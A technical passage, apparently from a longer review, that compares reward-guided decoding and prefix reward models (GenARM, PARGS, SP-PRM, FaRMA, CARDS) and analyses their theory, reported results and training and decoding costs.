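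*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model, π_r, and scores each token by its log-probability under that model. The reward of a response is the sum of these scores, Σ_t log π_r(y_t | y_1:t−1). Training multiplies the rewards of the two finished responses in each pair by a constant β_r, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. This is DPO's loss without the reference model. To choose the next token, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by π_r(y_t | y_1:t−1)^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. A single pass through each model gives the scores of all candidates.

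As with DPO, the probabilities must add up to 1, which ties the prefix scores to the scores of finished responses. But without a reference model, the scores mean something different. If β_r is 1 and π_r fits every comparison exactly, a prefix's score is the logarithm of the sum of e^r(y) over all its completions, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, prefix A scores log(e⁶ + e⁻⁶), or 6.00, and B scores 4 if it has only one ending. If there are ten ways to word that ending, each with a reward of 4, B's score rises to 6.30, above A's. The score therefore increases with the number of acceptable endings, however unlikely the base model is to write them.

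The GenARM paper's main theorem states that log-probabilities can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that GenARM can guide a base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could produce. But the theorem concerns finished responses, and the decoder converts scores to probabilities at every token. In the example with ten endings, GenARM's rule starts with A 42% of the time, compared with 79% for the exact policy, so GenARM, like PARGS, has to be justified by experiment.

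### GenARM's results

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 compared GenARM's responses with those of four other methods. The table gives percentages.

| GenARM compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| CARDS | 54.7 | 5.2 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 |

Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens and scores the result with a full-sequence reward model. The paper reports error margins below one percentage point, but with 300 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about 5.6 points. GenARM is therefore level with DPO, clearly ahead of ARGS and Transfer-Q, and about 2.6 standard errors ahead of CARDS.

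Some of the gain over the other decoding methods may not come from preference training. In this experiment π_r started as a copy of the base model, and the decoder multiplied the two sets of probabilities. Before any preference training, this squares the base probabilities and makes likely tokens more likely. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Guiding the base model with an untrained copy of itself would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

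Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter π_r to guide larger models from the Tulu 2 family on AlpacaEval 2. This guidance outperformed ARGS and best-of-16 at every size. ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning that model directly with DPO. These results again suggest that one set of prefix scores can guide several related base models.

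The main experiments don't compare GenARM with PARGS or Controlled Decoding, and Rashid and colleagues didn't include GenARM in their FaRMA tests, so the results don't show which of these methods is best. Xu and colleagues left mathematics and coding to future work.

### How well implicit token rewards generalise

The most encouraging recent result comes from training rather than decoding. In a January 2025 note added to their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues report PPO experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 Instruct model. Training with rewards for individual tokens produced scores of 45.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 49.3 on Arena-Hard, both automatic tests of responses, compared with 40.8 and 36.6 for a single reward for the whole response. The token rewards came from a separate reward model, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities of a DPO or GenARM model are equally reliable.

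There is a theoretical reason to expect such probabilities to depend too much on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the implicit reward of another. One factor in this effect compares a token from each response. If both tokens had a low probability before training, the factor is close to 1 when they are the same and close to 0 when they differ. Training on "use a metal lid" would then raise the implicit reward of another response containing "lid" much more than that of one recommending "a pan cover", even though the advice is the same.

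Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2024 that DPO models were good at picking the better of two complete responses to reasoning problems on RewardBench, but the implicit process reward model in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* was poor at finding the first wrong step in a solution. A model can give a bad solution a low total reward without assigning the low reward to the right token, and prefix scores depend on that assignment.

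Later work on GenARM has mostly extended it to several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM combines a separate π_r for each objective, while *PARM* (2025) uses one model whose parameters adjust to the user's priorities. *UniARM* (2026) builds on both. GenARM, PARM and UniARM define the reward as the same sum of log-probabilities, so any dependence on wording could affect all three. A developer can check for it by rewording the beginnings of responses without changing their meaning and measuring how much the scores change.

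## What extra prefix samples cost

Inherited labels need no annotators, and a comparison of two 50-token responses can supply up to 50 prefix pairs. But every pair takes computation, and the model probably learns less from later pairs in the same comparison than from the first. The amount of computation depends mainly on how the reward model processes text.

### Reading the text again for every cut

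In a bidirectional model, such as the DeBERTa network in the first PARGS experiments, each token's representation depends on the tokens before and after it. Adding a token changes the representations of all the others, so the model has to process the prompt and prefix again for each prefix. In a causal model, such as Llama or Gemma, a token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens. The score after token 20 is the same whether or not the text continues, so a single pass over the finished response gives the scores of all its prefixes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) describes this kind of training for Reward-Augmented Decoding.

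Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens and the response has 50. Separate passes over the 50 prefixes process

301 + 302 + … + 350 = 50 × 300 + 1,275 = 16,275 tokens.

A causal model processes 350 tokens, about 46 times fewer than 16,275. Most of the waste comes from the prompt, which accounts for 15,000 of the 16,275 tokens.

A causal model can train on all 50 cuts of a comparison by reading 700 tokens, 350 for each response. With only two random cuts, a bidirectional model reads four prefixes of about 325 tokens each, or 1,300 in total.

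Training on all the cuts at once means reusing a response's final score at the later cuts if it ends before the other response. Longer pairs also contribute more terms to the loss, so a 200-token pair would count four times as much as a 50-token pair. Reward-Augmented Decoding avoids this imbalance by making the weights of all prefixes of a text add up to 1.

### How many cuts PARGS needed

Rashid and colleagues trained PARGS on random samples of the available prefix pairs, and varied the sample size on Reddit summaries. A size of 2 means an average of two prefix pairs for each full-response comparison in the dataset. The times are for training on four RTX6000 GPUs.

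| Prefix pairs per comparison | Average reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 ± 0.22 | about 1 hour |
| 1.5 | 2.32 ± 0.19 | about 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 2.36 ± 0.20 | about 2 hours |
| 3 | 2.23 ± 0.20 | about 3 hours |

Training time grows in proportion to the number of prefix pairs, as expected when the model reads each prefix separately. At this rate, training on every prefix of 50-token summaries would take about 50 hours.

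Going from 1 to 1.5 cuts per comparison raised the reward by 0.68, or 2.3 standard errors of the difference, so one cut was probably too few. The three rewards at 1.5 cuts and above differ by at most 0.13, less than half a standard error. Rashid and colleagues reasonably conclude that returns diminish beyond 1.5, but the errors are too large to establish a plateau. The effect of using 3 cuts instead of 1.5 could be anywhere from a drop of 0.6 to a gain of 0.45, so the slight drop at 3 is not evidence of overfitting.

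The standard errors also cover only the variation between test prompts. Training on two different random samples of the same size could give different rewards, but the paper reports only one figure for each size.

With one prefix pair per comparison, PARGS did only slightly better than ARGS, which averaged 1.57. A clear gain appeared only with larger samples. Larger samples add both prefixes and training updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

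Larger samples also include more of the human comparisons. If all responses had the same length and the cuts were independent random draws, a sample of size 1 would miss 37% of the comparisons. The share would fall to 22% at 1.5, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3. Some of the early gain may therefore come from comparisons that the smallest sample left out. A developer can avoid leaving any out by cutting every comparison once before cutting any a second time.

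### Every token or a few random cuts

Xie and colleagues compared cutting responses at every token with cutting them at a few random positions by training SP-PRM on HH-RLHF each way. Both datasets had the same number of prefix pairs, so the one cut at every token used far fewer preference comparisons. If responses were 100 tokens long, 291,371 prefix pairs would come from about 2,900 comparisons with cuts at every token, and from about 58,000 with five cuts each.

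The table gives results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. The win-tie rate is the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated better than or equal to unguided responses. Diversity measures how rarely a response repeats short sequences of words, with 1 meaning no repetition.

| Search method | Win-tie rate, random cuts | Win-tie rate, every token | Diversity, random cuts | Diversity, every token |
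|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, greedy | 55.3 | 51.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Token-level beam search | 61.3 | 59.3 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 70.3 | 68.0 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| CARDS | 67.3 | 64.7 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-16 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-64 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Random cuts did better in every comparison, but by only 2.0 to 3.7 points. The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment. If each difference again has a standard error of about four points, none is clearly different from zero on its own, and the six results aren't independent. Xie and colleagues call the improvements minimal. The average reward was also higher with random cuts for five of the six methods. The exception was best-of-64, where it was 3.29 with cuts at every token and 3.24 with random ones.

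The larger gaps in diversity are consistent with a reward model trained on few comparisons overfitting to particular wordings and then steering the decoder into repeating them. Xie and colleagues say they avoid cutting at every token because of overfitting. However, the experiment changes both the number of comparisons and the number of cuts per comparison, so it shows at most that many comparisons with few cuts are better than few comparisons with many cuts.

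The Gemma reward model in this experiment is causal, so it could score all 100 cuts of a response in the same pass as five of them. Training runs with equal numbers of prefix pairs can therefore take different amounts of computation. A more useful test would be to train on every cut of all 58,000 comparisons, which would take about as much computation as training on five cuts of each, but the paper doesn't include it.

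SP-PRM also requires a reference model to check every prefix pair. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring the same text with the same model. Training a 2-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 6 units of computation, while scoring with a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes about 7. The check more than doubles the computation, although a developer can store the reference scores and reuse them in later training runs.

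### Why later cuts may add little

All prefix pairs cut from a comparison share one human judgement. If the annotator chose the wrong response, every cut inherits the mistake. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to agree. They use a formula for how many independent answers m related ones are worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

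where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same household. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each answer has variance s², the average of m correlated answers has variance s²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, whereas n independent answers have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

For prefixes, ρ would be the correlation between the noise in the training signals from two prefix pairs cut from the same comparison. If ρ is 0.8, four such pairs are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.18 independent labels.

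| Cuts per comparison | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

However many cuts a developer makes, they are worth at most 1/ρ labels. At a correlation of ρ = 0.8, that limit is 1.25 labels. The correlations in the table are invented. Neither Rashid and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured such a correlation or tested this explanation.

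The formula fits the flat part of the PARGS results, since a third cut at ρ = 0.8 raises the worth only from 1.11 to 1.15. It fits the other results less well. If every comparison gets at least one cut, the formula does not predict anything close to the jump in reward between sizes 1 and 1.5, which must have another cause, such as missed comparisons, extra updates or chance. For SP-PRM, the formula implies that the random cuts are worth about 19 times as many independent labels as the cuts at every token, yet the win-tie rates differed by less than four points. This may be because the reference model evaluates each prefix separately, which makes SP-PRM less dependent on the human labels. SP-PRM's reward model had also been trained on full responses beforehand.

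The formula also assumes that all cuts of a comparison are equally correlated. Prefixes of 20 and 21 tokens have nearly the same text, while prefixes of 5 and 50 tokens differ a lot, so a few widely spaced cuts should provide more information than the same number of adjacent ones.

Extra cuts can add systematic errors. When a wrong solution has a sound opening, each further cut within that opening adds another false label. These cuts take almost no extra compute with a causal model, but they can still harm the reward model. A developer who trains on every cut should therefore give early cuts less weight in tasks where the opening seldom decides the comparison.

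### The price of other signals

New information about prefixes has to come from another source, such as rollouts, which require generating more text. For the 50-token response, suppose the base model writes eight completions after each of tokens 10, 20, 30 and 40. It generates 8 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 800 tokens, 16 times the length of the response, and a reward model has to score all 32 completions. Eight completions at every position would take 9,800 generated tokens. Generating a token also takes longer than reading one with a reward model, because the base model generates tokens one at a time.

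CD-FUDGE, the simpler version of Controlled Decoding, needs much less compute because 50 generated tokens supply targets for 50 prefixes. These targets are noisy, and they share their noise, as inherited labels do, because all 50 depend on the same ending.

Rashid and colleagues object that Controlled Decoding needs new rollouts and retraining for every new base model. PARGS needs neither, because its labels come from a fixed dataset. Controlled Decoding's scorer has worked on related models without retraining, so a developer could test the existing scorer on a small set of prompts before retraining it.

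Step labels take more human time than preference labels. For the wrong school-trip solution, an annotator who stops at the first error makes four judgements, whereas one preference label covers both complete solutions. Judging a step also takes more care than comparing two final answers. To reduce this work, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a scheme in which annotators label only every k-th step. Setting k = 1 gives nearly full step-by-step supervision, and once k reaches the number of steps, annotators label only the outcome. With k = 3, they make a third as many judgements, but they miss any mistake in an unlabelled step that doesn't affect a labelled one.

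Implicit process rewards need no step labels at all. Yuan and colleagues proposed them in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is a language model π_θ trained on outcomes, and the score of a step is

β · Σ log [π_θ(token) / π_ref(token)],

added up over the tokens in the step. This is the same log ratio that gives DPO models their token rewards. One pass through each of the two language models gives the scores of all steps, so the extra cost is mostly the memory and computation for the second model. The labels are free only in the sense that nobody has to write them. As with DPO models, the reward may still fall on the wrong step.

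### Can outcome labels replace step labels?

Whether step labels are worth collecting depends partly on how much a model can learn from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under a condition on the data, training a policy from outcomes is statistically no harder than training it from step rewards, except for factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

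In their setting, a solution has H steps, each with a true reward, and the data contain only the total R. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one with the smallest squared error

(r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²,

summed over all solutions. The estimated step rewards then replace the missing ones, and any algorithm designed for step rewards can use them.

Let J(π) be the average true reward of solutions written by policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be the average according to the estimated rewards. With n solutions and M candidate functions, one of which is the true one, Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

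|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / n).

To keep this bound fixed when the number of steps doubles, a developer needs eight times as much data. This is polynomial growth.

C measures the condition on the data that Jia and colleagues call state-action coverage. Each pair of a situation (state) and a next step (action) has a ratio, which is the probability that π reaches that situation and takes that step, divided by the corresponding probability for the policy that wrote the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If π makes some move in 20% of its solutions and the data contain it in 2%, C is at least 10. If the data never contain it, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

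Simpler analyses use the same ratio for complete solutions, where it can be exponentially larger. Suppose the data-writing policy tosses a coin to choose between two options at each of ten steps, while π always takes the first option. The ratio for the complete solution is 2^10, or 1,024. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for individual steps is 2.

For language models, this advantage depends on what counts as a situation. In token-by-token generation, a situation is normally the whole text so far. The last situation and the last token then identify the complete response, so the two ratios are equal, and C is 1,024 in the example. The exponential advantage requires treating different texts as the same situation, such as all school-trip solutions that have correctly found that the pupils must share £240. A network may learn to do this in part, but the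 theorem doesn't show that it will.

The guarantee also covers only a policy's average total reward. If a reward function gives every finished solution the right total but assigns all of it to the last token, then Ĵ(π) equals J(π) for every policy. That function scores every unfinished prefix as zero, so the guarantee doesn't conflict with Theorem 1 of the PARGS paper. The guarantee supports using outcome data to train a language model, but it doesn't ensure that the scores can be used to choose the next token.

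Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that, when rollouts are available, a step's advantage under any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while using the expected final reward can lead to a worse policy. A developer with rollouts should therefore reward each step for the change in the estimated chance of success rather than for the chance itself.

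All this concerns learning from a fixed dataset. When a learner must explore by trying actions and observing the results, outcomes can be much less informative. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a fundamental gap between outcome feedback and per-step rewards, using a problem that known algorithms solve efficiently when they receive a reward at every step.

### What the scores cost during decoding

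Training happens once, but a decoder needs prefix scores for every response it generates. The FaRMA paper by Rashid and colleagues reports the average number of model calls per Reddit summary and the total time for 100 summaries.

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Total calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 657 | 32 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 663 | 29 |
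| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 642 | 31 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 338 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 107 | 5 |

The unguided base model took two minutes. Most of the gap between PARGS and FaRMA arises because PARGS calls the reward model separately for each of the ten candidates. On dialogue, PARGS made 845 calls per response and FaRMA made 180. The gap was smaller there because FaRMA's responses were longer.

CARDS keeps sampling segments until one exceeds a reward threshold, so raising the threshold can produce better responses but takes more time. Higher thresholds raised the average reward of its summaries from 1.73 to 2.16 in a 45-minute run and to 2.60 in a 78-minute run. FaRMA's summaries averaged 2.05, and it is the better choice when speed matters.

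The number of calls says little about how much text each call processes. For the 300-token prompt and 50-token response, with ten candidates per token, the totals are:

| Reward model | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Bidirectional, one score per call | 162,750 |
| Causal with stored computations, one score per candidate | 800 |
| Causal with stored computations, all next tokens scored at once | about 350 |

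The earlier estimate was that PARGS adds 4.3 times the computation of GPT2-large, or 0.47 times that of Llama-2-7B. It counts one token per candidate, which is right for a causal model that stores its earlier computations, but the reward model was DeBERTa, which has to read the whole text again for each candidate. In this example, the added computation would be about 200 times that of GPT2-large and 22 times that of Llama-2-7B. The time would grow less than this because a GPU can read many tokens in parallel, but a causal reward model is still better for decoding.

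Scoring all next tokens at once may reduce accuracy. The scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A model that processes each candidate separately can in principle set each cell independently. A model that scores all tokens at once typically computes one list of d numbers for the prefix and another for each token, then combines them to get the score. Troshin and colleagues show that the rank of the resulting table, a measure of how many independent patterns it contains, can't exceed d. This limit could make the scores less accurate for rules that depend closely on context, such as a list of which surnames may follow which first names.

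Troshin and colleagues trained a fast model to imitate the scores of Reward-Augmented Decoding, a slower method. The fast model matched the slower one at avoiding toxic text and did slightly better at controlling sentiment. When they trained the fast model directly on labelled texts instead, it did slightly worse. But toxicity and sentiment often depend on single words, so these tasks are an easy test. Preferences about factual accuracy or reasoning could depend more on context.

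Fine-tuning adds no computation during decoding. Rashid and colleagues say DPO and PPO take more resources to train, but their own timings don't clearly support this. For summaries, training FaRMA took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 4.7 GPU-hours, while DPO took 150 minutes on one, or 2.5 GPU-hours. On UltraFeedback, FaRMA took 5.9 hours and DPO took 3.7 on the faster A100. The DPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and the reward model for summaries was as large as the base model. A smaller reward model, or one shared by several base models, would change the comparison.

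The extra decoding time also grows with use. PARGS took 29 minutes longer than the base model to generate 100 summaries. If it ran on the same kind of GPU, its extra decoding time would exceed the DPO training time after about 520 summaries. FaRMA took three minutes longer per 100 and would reach that point after about 5,000. For a model that answers many requests, fine-tuning therefore takes less GPU time in total, provided the developer has the weights. Guidance makes more sense when the weights are unavailable, when the base model changes often, or when each user needs a different reward.
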